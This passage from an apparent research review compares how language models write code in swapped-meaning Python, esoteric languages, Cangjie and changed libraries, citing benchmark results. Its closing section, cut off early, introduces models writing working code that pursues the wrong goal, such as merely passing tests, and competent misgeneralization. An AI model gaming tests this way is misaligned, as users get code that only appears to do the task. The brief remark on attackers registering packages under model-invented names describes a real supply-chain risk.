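| Ministral 3 8B | 99% | 79% | 77% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 99% | 79% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 32% | 25% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 69% | 49% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 96% | 74% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 99% | 81% | 72% |

Larger models did at least as well with swapped meanings as smaller ones, so these results show no inverse scaling in accuracy. But the accuracy gap between usual and swapped meanings hardly narrowed with scale. Swapping meanings lowered Ministral's accuracy by 18 points at 3 billion parameters and 20 at 14 billion, even though its loss from new symbols shrank from 40 points to 8.

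The design of the test may explain why accuracy with swapped meanings levelled off near 80%. Of the five errors, only division by zero depends directly on a swapped operator. Under the new rules, `5 * 0` is a division by zero and `5 / 0` is a valid multiplication. Programs with this error make up one-sixth of the test, so a model that missed all of them but got everything else right would score about 83%. Marinov and colleagues found that swapping the operators lowered accuracy on this error. Larger models may therefore have improved on the rest of the task while still treating the operators as if they had their usual meanings.

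The same design may explain why new symbols were usually harder than swapped ones here, unlike in the earlier study. The new symbols also replaced keywords such as `break`, which the swap did not change. Two of the other errors involve these keywords.

Researchers still use altered meanings to study how models reason about programs. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), for example, combines unfamiliar operators with inverted conditions for loops and branches. The effect on coding agents is less clear, because none of the experiments above let a model run its code and correct it. An agent that wrote `print(len(x))` after the swap would see an error on its first run. If the prompt swapped `min` and `max` instead, the familiar program would often run without an error but return the wrong number, and the agent would have to test the result to notice.

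## Programming languages that models have rarely seen

The tests in the previous section changed the meaning of a few familiar names and operators. An unfamiliar language can change the whole form of a program while the problem stays the same. If a model solves a problem in Python but not in such a language, it may not know the syntax, the language may be hard for anyone to write, or the model may never have had a general method and was only repeating familiar Python.

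### Rare, new and deliberately strange languages

Researchers call a programming language "low-resource" when it has relatively little public code, but the amount varies widely. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) applies the label to both Racket, with about 22,000 public code repositories, and R, with 981,000. Julia, a language for scientific computing, has 81,000. CodeNet, a large collection of programs, contains 10,800 Julia samples and 3.2 million Python samples, according to *Selective Left-Shift* (2026). Models have therefore seen some Julia and probably a lot of R. *Selective Left-Shift* assumes that they have seen almost no Ballerina, a language for cloud services.

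New languages are rare only temporarily. Huawei released Cangjie in June 2024 for writing apps for its HarmonyOS system. Little public Cangjie code existed when researchers first tested models on it, but later models may have seen more. Apart from its rarity, Cangjie is an ordinary language designed for practical work.

Esoteric languages are deliberately strange. *Let's Take Esoteric Programming Languages Seriously* (2025) describes a "minimalist" group of languages with very few operations, of which Brainfuck is the best known. A model's failure in Brainfuck is harder to interpret than a failure in Julia, because Brainfuck is awkward to use as well as rare.

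Suppose a program must read two digits, such as `34`, and print their sum. In Python, this takes two short lines:

```python
a, b = input()
print(int(a) + int(b))
```

In Brainfuck, it can be written as:

```
,>++++++[<-------->-],[<+>-]<.
```

Brainfuck's memory is a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and a pointer marks the current cell. The language has no variable names and no way to write a number directly. `>` and `<` move the pointer right and left, `+` and `-` add one to the current cell or subtract one from it, `,` reads a character and `.` prints one. Square brackets repeat the code between them until the current cell is zero.

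Computers store the character "3" as 51 and "4" as 52, so the program must subtract 48 to turn a character into its value. It reads "3" into the first cell, puts 6 in the second, and subtracts 8 from the first cell six times, which leaves 3. It then reads "4" and adds 52, which gives 55, the code for "7". If the digits were 5 and 7, the result would be 60, and the program would print "<" instead of 12. Sums above 9 require separate code to work out each digit.

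### EsoLang-Bench

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on 80 problems in five esoteric languages. Besides Brainfuck, these are Befunge-98, whose commands sit on a grid and can be run in any of four directions; Whitespace, which uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks; Unlambda, which has functions but no variables; and Shakespeare, whose programs look like plays. The benchmark appeared in March 2026, and the results here come from the May revision.

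The problems fall into four difficulty levels of 20 each. Easy ones include adding two integers and reversing a piece of text. Medium ones include factorials and sorting, hard ones include counting prime numbers, and extra-hard ones include finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. A program must pass six tests to count as correct.

Every prompt contained documentation for the language. Sharma and Chopra compared five methods:

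- The model answers from the documentation alone.
- The prompt also includes three solved examples.
- The model sees the interpreter's output after each attempt and can revise its program up to five times.
- A second call to a model comments on the errors before each revision.
- One call plans the solution, another writes the code and a third criticizes it.

The table gives the highest score any of the five models reached with each method. The project counts are the number of GitHub projects tagged with each language's name. Python has 684,596.

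| Language | Tagged projects | Documentation only | Three examples | Interpreter feedback | Feedback and critic | Planner, coder and critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 3.8% | 6.2% | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 6.2% | 8.8% | 11.2% | 10.0% | 8.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 0% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.2% |

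No model solved a medium, hard or extra-hard problem in any of the five languages. With interpreter feedback, GPT-5.4 solved 9 of the 20 easy problems in Befunge-98 and 5 of the 20 in Brainfuck. In Python, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems, and Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B each solved 79.

Drawing more samples helped little. GPT-5.4's score on Befunge-98 rose from 5.0% with one sample to 8.8% with eight. Interpreter feedback helped somewhat more, but it also revealed the inputs and expected outputs of the grading tests, so those scores may be slightly too high.

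The kind of failure varied by language. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of GPT-5.4's programs were valid but crashed or gave wrong answers. In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of its attempts were not valid programs. In Whitespace, models kept adding visible characters, such as an introductory sentence in English, even when instructed not to.

### Agents that write programs to write programs

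Three months later, agents solved most of the same problems. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave six coding agents a reference sheet for each language, a workspace for files and unlimited runs of an interpreter. Each agent worked through the 80 problems in order and could reuse its earlier files. It could submit up to three solutions per problem, which were graded by tests with hidden inputs and expected outputs. The study left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow.

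The table shows the number of problems solved out of 80, alongside each model's published score on SWE-bench Verified.

| Agent's model | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 | 79.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 | 73.0% |
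| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 73.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 76.8% |

Models that look similar on ordinary Python projects thus differ enormously in these languages. Their scaffolds also differed, but this probably explains little of the gap between the top models. When Sharma and colleagues moved GPT-5.4 and Opus to a common scaffold, each solved only one or two fewer problems in Brainfuck and Befunge-98.

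The strongest agents often wrote Python programs that printed Brainfuck programs, instead of writing Brainfuck by hand. The prompt did not suggest this technique, which is called metaprogramming. In Python, the expression `"-" * 48` produces 48 minus signs, and a function can generate the right pointer movements for any two cells. The agent can then refer to cells by name and reuse tested pieces, such as a routine for printing numbers.

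One problem asks for a program that adds two integers, and its tests include negative numbers and sums such as 999 + 1. Opus first wrote a Brainfuck program of 1,884 characters directly, and it failed. Opus then wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code. The generated program was 24,500 characters long and passed all six tests.

To measure how much the technique mattered, Sharma and colleagues required the two strongest agents to write Brainfuck directly. Opus then solved 27 problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79. Both also did much worse on Befunge-98. The researchers enforced the requirement by removing the agents' command line, so part of the drop may come from losing the command line's other uses. Python was not essential to the technique. Opus solved 63 Brainfuck problems with generators in JavaScript and 55 with generators in Rust, while GPT-5.4 solved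 77 and 79.

Weaker agents were allowed to use the same technique, but telling them about it helped little. The researchers gave three of them written advice based mainly on Opus's work, then added a library of Python functions for building programs in each language. The library contained no solved problems.

| Agent's model | Brainfuck, no help | With advice | With advice and library | Befunge-98, no help | With advice | With advice and library |
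|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could use the building blocks but had not managed to construct them, and Haiku could not combine even finished ones. Similarly, extra interpreter runs helped Opus in both languages and Sonnet in Befunge-98, but Haiku solved almost nothing however many runs it had.

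### Do low scores show memorization?

The March 2026 project page for *EsoLang-Bench* concluded that code generation "relies on training data memorization rather than genuine programming reasoning". The reasoning behind this can be set out in five steps:

1. Models solve nearly all the problems in Python.
2. The problems can also be solved in the esoteric languages, and the prompt contains the documentation needed to do so.
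3. A model that solved the Python problems by reasoning could apply the same reasoning in another documented language.
4. Models solve almost none of the problems in the esoteric languages.
5. Their success in Python therefore comes from memorization, not reasoning.

The scores support the claims about what models can do in Python and what they fail to do in esoteric languages when prompted. One of the researchers used the documentation to solve most of the problems, which is good evidence that it is sufficient. However, the researcher could test each program in an interpreter, and a model working from the documentation alone could not.

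The argument is weakest in assuming that reasoning would carry over so easily. Many good Python programmers would probably struggle to write a sorting program in Brainfuck, especially without running it, and we would not conclude from this that they had memorized Python. Sharma and Chopra did not test people, so their benchmark cannot show how a competent programmer would do under the same conditions.

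They reply that difficulty alone cannot explain such low scores, because AI systems have solved olympiad problems and made new mathematical discoveries. But a problem can be hard because it needs a clever idea or because it needs thousands of small steps without a mistake. Opus's working Brainfuck program for adding two numbers was 24,500 characters long, though the task needs no clever idea. Success in mathematics is weak evidence of whether a model can write such a program in one attempt.

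Scarcity of training data does not fully explain the scores either. Whitespace has more tagged projects than Befunge-98 (125 compared with 86), but no model solved any Whitespace problems by prompting, while Befunge-98 had the highest scores. When the models worked as agents, Whitespace became the easiest of the four languages, and even Haiku solved 65 problems. Whitespace's instructions for arithmetic and reading numbers are fairly conventional. The earlier zeros therefore seem to reflect the difficulty of writing invisible characters more than an inability to solve the problems in Whitespace.

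The agents' results are the strongest evidence against the conclusion. GPT-5.4 solved 98.8% of the Brainfuck problems as an agent, but at most 6.2% with prompting. An interpreter does not supply memorized solutions, so the model must have been able to work out a method that its single answers did not show. The March project page already included some agent results, but the highest Brainfuck score it listed was only 13.8%.

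Memorization may explain part of the agent's success. Metaprogramming turns an unfamiliar problem back into a familiar one, since the agent mostly writes Python, and the models may also have seen Brainfuck generators in their training data, which Sharma and colleagues could not inspect. But the agent still had to work out which Brainfuck code to generate, and when the researchers banned generators, GPT-5.4 solved 36% of the problems, about six times its best score with prompting.

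The low scores show that a model's ability to write a correct program in a single answer depends heavily on the language, but not that its Python programs are memorized. The original abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* included the memorization claim, but the abstract of the May revision omits it and describes the benchmark as a measure of generalization to unfamiliar languages. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that isolating the effect of scarce training data would require a controlled experiment, such as training models on varying amounts of an invented language.

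### Learning Cangjie from its documentation

Cangjie is a better test of how models handle an unfamiliar language that people use in practice. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built Cangjie-bench, which has 155 code-writing tasks adapted from HumanEval, 165 translations from Java and 32 programs to repair. Their agent can browse and search the official documentation, look up data types, run snippets of code and submit a solution to visible tests. It has up to 15 turns, and its final program must pass held-out tests to count as correct.

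Shen and colleagues compared this agent with two forms of retrieval, in which software finds passages of documentation and adds them to the prompt. The model searches once in the simpler form, while the other lets it search up to five times but not run code. The table shows the share of code-writing tasks solved.

| Method | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Max | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.2% | 7.7% | 45.2% |
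| One search | 40.0% | 46.5% | 59.4% |
| Repeated searches | 47.1% | 52.9% | 65.8% |
| Agent with documentation and compiler | 63.2% | 73.6% | 81.9% |

Removing either semantic search of the documentation or the ability to run code lowered Qwen3-Max's score as an agent from 73.6% to 53.6%.

A model fine-tuned on Cangjie solved 34.8% of the code-writing tasks, fewer than any of the three agents. But the fine-tuned model has only 6.7 billion parameters and derives from an older DeepSeek model, so this is not a fair comparison of methods. On translation from Java, another small fine-tuned model scored 61.2%, better than all three larger models with repeated searches (40.6% to 57.6%) but worse than the agents (64.2% to 76.4%). Fine-tuning may therefore work well for a narrow task. A direct test would be to fine-tune one of the larger models and compare it with the same model working as an agent.

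Many of the models' failures came from not knowing basic syntax. In *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on a separate set of 248 Cangjie tasks. GPT-5 solved 4.8% without help, 50.4% with a 2,146-token syntax guide, and 66.9% when working as an agent with the documentation and compiler. About 84% of the six models' failures without help came from syntax borrowed from other languages, such as an `if` condition without the parentheses that Cangjie requires.

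The gain from a short guide also casts doubt on the claim in the workshop version of *EsoLang-Bench* that material in a prompt mainly activates what a model learned in training and does not teach it anything new. Three solved examples made no significant difference in the esoteric languages, but GPT-5 clearly used new information about Cangjie. Prompt material may help more when the language resembles a familiar one. Sharma and Chopra note that in an earlier study, *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a language derived from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%.

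Familiar code can also hurt performance, as it did when researchers redefined Python's names. With the syntax guide, GPT-5 solved 64.0% of the HumanEval tasks in Cangjie from a description alone, but only 44.5% when the prompt also contained a correct Python solution. The solution seems to have led it to use Python syntax that the Cangjie compiler rejects. When GPT-5 worked as an agent that could correct such errors, it did slightly better with the Python solution than without it.

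Agents can solve fewer tasks than simpler prompting, even when they use more tokens. Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-5 the syntax guide and sampled ten programs per task, using tests to pick out a correct one. This solved 96.3% of the HumanEval tasks, compared with 84.8% for a single agent run that used about eight times as many tokens. Two weaker models, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Coder, also solved fewer tasks as agents than with one prompt containing the guide.

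Compiler feedback was also effective in Idris, an established but little-used language. In *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation*, Li and Krishnamachari (2026) found that GPT-5 solved 22 of 56 Idris exercises unaided, compared with 45 of 50 in Python. When it was given compiler errors and failed tests and allowed to retry repeatedly, it solved 54 of the 56.

### Whether the gap narrows with capability

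A fair comparison of languages should use the same problems and tests for each. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) adapts LiveCodeBench to do this. Each program reads its input and prints its output as plain text, so one set of tests works for all 12 languages. The paper tests 24 open models, and the results below cover problems published between February and May 2025. The third column is the average score across the 11 languages other than Python.

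| Model | Python | Other languages | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 46.3% | 32.8% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 53.5% | 41.4% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.6% | 47.8% | 17.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6% | 59.5% | 6.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 71.1% | 67.5% | 5.1% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron 32B | 64.4% | 18.9% | 70.7% |
| Seed-Coder 8B | 22.1% | 23.1% | None |

Larger Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models lost a smaller share of their Python success rate in other languages. But training can matter more than size. OpenReasoning-Nemotron beat Qwen3 32B in Python but did far worse in other languages, solving 2.8% of the problems in Rust. Ivanova and colleagues attribute its poor results outside Python to a lack of explicit training in multiple languages. Seed-Coder, the weakest model in the table, had no gap between Python and the other languages.

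All 12 languages are popular, so these results provide little evidence about rare ones. But they show that a high Python score can be a poor predictor of performance even in well-known languages such as Go and JavaScript.

When models answer prompts, even the strongest solve very few problems in esoteric languages, so the gap between these languages and Python barely narrows as models improve. When models work as agents, the strongest do almost as well in esoteric languages as in Python. GPT-5.4 solved every problem in Python and an average of 99.7% in the four esoteric languages, whereas Kimi K2.5 solved 98.8% in Python and 11.3% in the others. The strongest agents were much better than the weaker ones at using documentation and error messages to develop a working method.

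On Cangjie-bench, by contrast, tools helped the weaker models most. The gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 shrank from 42 points without help to 19 points when both worked as agents. All three models in that comparison were capable enough to use the tools, and the documentation contained much of the information they lacked. Brainfuck's rules fit on a single page, so the main difficulty was using them to write useful programs.

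Unaided scores in a new language are a less reliable sign of capability. Claude's score of 45.2% suggests that it had learned some Cangjie in training. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, Kimi-K2 solved 15.3% of the tasks without help and GPT-5 solved 4.8%. When both had the same syntax guide, GPT-5 did better.

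## Libraries that are private, new or changed since training

Even a program in a familiar language usually depends on libraries, which are collections of functions that other programmers have written. To use a library, a model must know its interface: the names of its functions, the arguments each one takes and what each one returns. The rules of the language don't determine these details. A charting library's main function could be called `plot` or `draw_chart`, and a model that has never seen the library can only guess.

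A library can be unfamiliar to a model in three ways. A private library belongs to one company, so public training data contains almost no code that uses it. A library released after the model's training cutoff is just as unfamiliar to that model, but its documentation is public and later models will probably learn it. If developers have changed a library's interface since the model was trained, the model's knowledge of that library is outdated.

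*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a simple example of the third case. Older versions of SciPy, a library for scientific computing, have a function that divides numbers into ranges and counts how many fall into each:

```python
import scipy
counts, edges = scipy.histogram([1, 2, 2, 3])
```

SciPy's developers later removed this function from the library's main namespace, so the second line now causes an error. The programmer must call the equivalent function in another library, NumPy:

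```python
import numpy
counts, edges = numpy.histogram([1, 2, 2, 3])
```

Outdated calls don't always fail visibly, because developers often mark a function as deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using it, but leave it working for years. In *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026), the baseline model's pass@1 was 30.5% when programs using deprecated functions could pass and 22.0% when they could not. More than a quarter of its working programs therefore relied on deprecated functions.

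### Writing code for a particular version

Many projects stay on an old version of a library to avoid breaking other code, so the newest interface isn't always the right one. *VersiCode* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark, covers more than 300 Python libraries. It hides part of some existing code, which the model must fill in. Most answers are graded by comparing text, but one subset is graded by running tests. On that subset, GPT-4o correctly filled in a missing name 71.2% of the time when the prompt stated the library's version and 71.0% when it didn't.

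*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) runs every program the models write. Each of its 328 problems involves a documented change in one of 26 Python libraries, and the prompt names the version to use. The versions date from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models had probably seen them in training. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can choose between interfaces it has seen, rather than use a new one. The best models of early 2025 passed the held-out tests on 48% to 51% of problems.

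Some of those tests check more than whether the program works. In one problem, GPT-4o mini drew a chart with the seaborn library using the argument `bw=1.5`, which the required version replaces with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. The benchmark's own test produced the error because it checks for the old argument, so the score partly measures whether models use the recommended interface.

The largest of these benchmarks, *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026), has about 124,000 questions on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. Models fill in a missing call in real code, name a function from a description, or list a function's arguments from memory. The benchmark compares "stable" functions, which are the same in every version, with "evolving" ones, which developers added, removed or changed. An earlier benchmark, LibEvolutionEval (2024), also covers version-specific code, but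 Cipollone and colleagues object that most of its functions are unchanged and that its score mixes version errors with other mistakes.

| Model | Stable functions | Evolving functions | Absolute drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 points |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 points |

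More capable models had a smaller relative drop in score from stable to evolving functions, but within one family the larger model did not. Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters scored higher than the 122-billion version on both stable and evolving functions, but its score on evolving functions was 85.9% of its score on stable ones, compared with 87.8% for the smaller model. The newer commercial models may do better partly because their training data is more recent.

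Confusion between versions may explain only part of the drop. A recently added function appears in less public code than an old one, so models may have learned it less well. This would also help explain why the gap was widest for the latest versions.

As in *VersiCode*, stating the library version barely affected accuracy. On evolving PyTorch functions in real code, GPT-4.1 went from 61.3% to 62.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 77.2% to 77.1%. Adding a description of the missing function without its name raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. The description mainly identifies which function the programmer wanted, though Cipollone and colleagues treat the gain as a benefit of documentation.

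### Invented functions and packages

When a model doesn't know the right function, it may make up a plausible name. The table shows how often models did this when asked to name an evolving function from its description. A name counts as made up if it appears in none of the versions that Cipollone and colleagues tracked.

| Model | PyTorch | NumPy | SciPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 52.9% | 19.7% | 42.8% |
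| Qwen3.5 397B | 33.8% | 7.4% | 17.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.2% | 9.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.7% | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.9% | 5.3% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.7% | 1.3% | 5.5% |

Larger models and more recently trained models invented fewer names, although GPT-5.5 was no better than GPT-5.4 on two of the three libraries. These rates are higher than users would normally see, since surrounding code offers clues. When the models completed real code, GPT-5.5 invented 0.5% to 3.7% of names, depending on the library, and the largest Qwen model invented 8.4% to 18.3%.

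In the naming task, GPT-5.5 more often chose a real function that was not the intended one, in 8.0% to 11.1% of cases. This mistake can be harder to catch, because an invented function causes an error as soon as the program calls it, while the wrong real function may run and return a wrong result.

Models can also invent whole installable packages. In *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025), six models from 2024 answered 112 Python questions from Stack Overflow. Their programs imported 87 different libraries, four of which (4.6%) were in neither Python's standard library nor its public package index.

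Most of the mismatches behind this 4.6% arose because a library's name in code can differ from the name of its package, so the figure does not measure how often models invent libraries. For example, programmers write `import cv2` to use a package called `opencv-python`. The code was valid, but only two of the six models explained how to install what it needed.

All six models also used the placeholder name `myapp`, which is also the name of a real package, so a developer who installed everything the code imported would get an unrelated package. If an attacker registered a harmful package under an invented name, a developer could install it in the same way.

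The study provides little evidence about unfamiliar libraries. The questions date from before the training cutoffs of all six models, so contamination is possible. The models also favoured established libraries, whose median age was nearly eight years. The models might invent packages more often when asked about an obscure subject.

### Why a model may keep using the old interface

When a model is told that an interface has changed, its training still biases it toward the old code, as happened when researchers swapped Python's built-in names. For example, the model may have seen `histogram` after `scipy.` many times in training, but it sees the replacement only once, in the notice.

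Ashik and colleagues collected 270 changes that appeared in Python libraries after December 2023 and tested 11 models with earlier training cutoffs. Each model had to write a short program using the new interface, given either a brief notice of the change or the notice plus full documentation. With the notice alone, the models tried to use the new interface in 74.6% of programs, and 42.6% of those ran without an error. Adding documentation raised these figures to 92.9% and 66.4%. Multiplying each pair gives an overall success rate of roughly 32% with the notice alone and 62% with documentation. These rates count every program that used the new interface and ran without an error, whether or not its result was right.

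If models fail because they recall old versions of functions, changed functions should be harder than new ones, which have no old version. With documentation, models tried to use the new interface for 87.1% of changed functions and about 97% of new ones, which fits this explanation. When models did try the new interface, their programs also ran less often for changed functions, but this difference comes almost entirely from CodeLlama 13B. Without that model, the averages are 62.6% for changed functions and 62.9% for new ones.

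Even with documentation and extra instructions to reason and check their work, the models ignored the change in 195 programs. In these, they more often left out what the notice asked for (42.1%) than used only the old interface (16.4%). Among the programs that tried the new interface but didn't run, the most common reported cause was wrong arguments (26.6%).

Ashik and colleagues conclude that larger models adopt changes more often but don't consistently produce more programs that run. However, they calculate the share that run only from programs that tried the new interface. Out of all 128 changed functions, DeepSeek-Coder wrote a program that used the new interface and ran for 45% at 1.3 billion parameters, 60% at 6.7 billion and 62% at 33 billion. The DeepSeek-R1 models based on Qwen did so for 30% at 1.5 billion, 53% at 7 billion and 57% at 32 billion. Larger models did better in both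 families, with most of the gain between the smallest and middle sizes. CodeLlama showed no such trend.

Newer models still mix up library versions. Cipollone and colleagues had models list the arguments of functions whose arguments had changed between versions. GPT-5.5 gave arguments from the wrong version in 4.0% to 6.3% of its answers, and GPT-5.1 did so in 6.4% to 12.2%.

### What kind of documentation helps

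Documentation helped models only modestly with private libraries in *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), even though no habits from training stood in the way. Outsiders can't publish tests of private code, so the researchers used two recent public libraries as stand-ins. For one of them, numba-cuda, which runs Python code on graphics processors, they wrote 187 tasks that each need nearly seven of its functions on average. They gave the models exact documentation for every function required.

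| Model | pass@1, no documentation | pass@1, exact documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 10.6% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35.9% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 30.0% | 39.0% |

Larger models gained slightly more points, but none solved half the tasks. A model could solve some tasks without documentation by writing the same functionality itself instead of using the library.

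One failure involved the second library, ndonnx, which works with arrays of numbers. The documentation said that `multiply` needs at least one input in the library's own array format and that `asarray` converts ordinary data into that format. Although this information was available to the model, it called `multiply` on the raw data without using `asarray` first, and the program failed.

Documentation helped far more in *NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which separates the documentation into parts. The main test uses 1,670 tasks built around functions added or changed since the end of 2023. The table shows how many tasks Qwen2.5-Coder 7B solved with each kind of information.

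| Information in the prompt | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Explanation of how the function works | 3.2% |
| Name and arguments | 43.0% |
| Source code | 50.0% |
| Examples of use | 67.2% |
| Name, arguments and examples | 69.5% |
| Everything | 71.4% |

Examples were the most useful single part for all six models in the study, including Qwen2.5-Coder at 14 and 32 billion parameters. For new functions, adding the name and arguments to the examples hardly affected success (68.5% versus 69.1%). For changed functions, it raised success from 61.2% to 71.4%, probably because an example doesn't always show what has changed.

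Differences in design help explain the gap between the two studies' results. Zhang and colleagues supplied each function's description and arguments but no examples, and their tasks require several unfamiliar functions rather than one. *NovelAPIBench* keeps only tasks that the tested model fails three times without help and that a stronger model can solve with the documentation. This selection makes documentation look more effective than it would on an ordinary set of tasks.

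In practice, a system must first find the right documentation. When *NovelAPIBench* replaced the exact documentation with the five closest search results, the success rate fell from 71.4% to 51.0%. Even on tasks where the search found the right function, the success rate was 6.4 points lower than with the exact documentation. The search results may have included only part of what the model needed, or the other functions may have distracted it.

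*Top General Performance = Top Domain Performance?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested ten older models in 12 areas, such as robotics and web development. Adding relevant context about each area improved results by about 38% on average. The models that did best on general benchmarks were not consistently the best in each area.

### Running the code

A model that can run its program may identify an outdated call from the error message. On *GitChameleon 2.0*, Misra and colleagues showed each model the error from a visible test when its first answer failed, then let it try again. The table shows success on the held-out tests.

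| Model | First answer | After seeing the error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 33.8% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.1% | 65.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 65.9% |

The smaller models did worse at first but caught up with or overtook the larger ones after seeing an error, so their main disadvantage seems to have been recalling the right interface. However, some of the improvement was specific to the visible tests, since every model's success rose more on those than on the held-out tests.

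Retrieved documentation helped less than error messages, raising GPT-4.1's success rate to 58.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's to 56.1%. But the search found only about half of the relevant documents, so better retrieval might narrow the difference.

Searching the web without running code could lower a model's score. GPT-4o solved 49.1% of the problems with a single answer to each, but only 23.9% to 33.5% as an agent with a search tool. When the agent could also run code, it solved 33.2% to 50.0%.

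Feedback helps only when the old call visibly fails. If a deprecated function still works, the program runs and the agent has no reason to look up the new one. Cipollone and colleagues argue that this limits agents in general, since they tend to read documentation only after noticing a gap in their knowledge. In a new language, by contrast, borrowed syntax usually fails to compile, which gives the agent an error to act on.

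A model can catch some errors without running its program by checking the code against the documentation. When Ashik and colleagues told their models to reason first and then review their code this way, the share of programs that ran rose from 66.4% to about 74%.

### Training on the library

Developers can also train a model on the new interface, so that users don't have to supply it each time. *CodeUpdateArena* (Liu, Pandit and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 161 invented changes to 54 Python functions and 670 tasks that require the changed versions. One change adds a `reverse` argument to NumPy's `argsort`, which returns the order that would sort a list. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test with the new function and fails at least one with the old function, which shows that it relies on the change.

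Fine-tuning small open models on the documentation of a library change did not help them use the change, though putting the same text in the prompt did. Fine-tuning on examples of the change in use helped more than putting documentation in the prompt, but stronger training on a change risked harming the model's other abilities.

A test can reduce the risk of contamination by using invented library changes or by regularly replacing its real ones. *Generative Compilation* (2026) used 30 Rust projects involving popular libraries whose interfaces had changed in the previous six months.

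*NovelAPIBench* fine-tuned a model on one set of functions and tested it on another. Without documentation, its success rate on the new set rose only from 0.3% to 2.3%. With documentation, it rose from 71.3% to between 82.8% and 85.3%, depending on the training method. The model had learned to use documentation better, but still needed it.

A company's private library may have too little code to train on, so Zhang and colleagues had models write their own training examples from the library's documentation. The method begins with simple tasks, combines them into harder ones, and discards any solution that fails generated tests or that a judging model rejects. In a trial without this filtering, 46% of the examples contained obvious runtime errors. Training on the filtered examples raised the success rates of three models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters by 13.5 to 31.7 percentage points.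 Similar models had gained less from exact documentation on numba-cuda. The researchers did not test the method on larger models, and a company would have to repeat at least some of the training whenever the library changed.

*Learning from Execution* (2026) proposes a way to avoid retraining. A model that only reads documentation retains nothing about the library between tasks, so the system saves lessons from programs that ran or failed and supplies them to the model in later tasks.

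## How a program can work and still pursue the wrong objective

When a model borrows syntax from another language or calls a function that no longer exists, the program usually fails and someone notices. Other programs run without errors and pass every test, but still do something the user did not ask for. The cause may be an ordinary bug, or the model may have written competent code for a different goal, such as passing the tests. The difference matters as models are scaled up, because a more skilled model should produce fewer bugs but may also be better at pursuing the wrong goal.

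### Three failures and the honest bug

A system shows competent misgeneralization when it acts skilfully and coherently in a new situation but pursues an objective other than the intended one. Open Philanthropy, a research funder, used the term in a 2021 call for proposals to describe a system that behaves well throughout its training but elsewhere uses the same abilities to pursue an undesirable objective.

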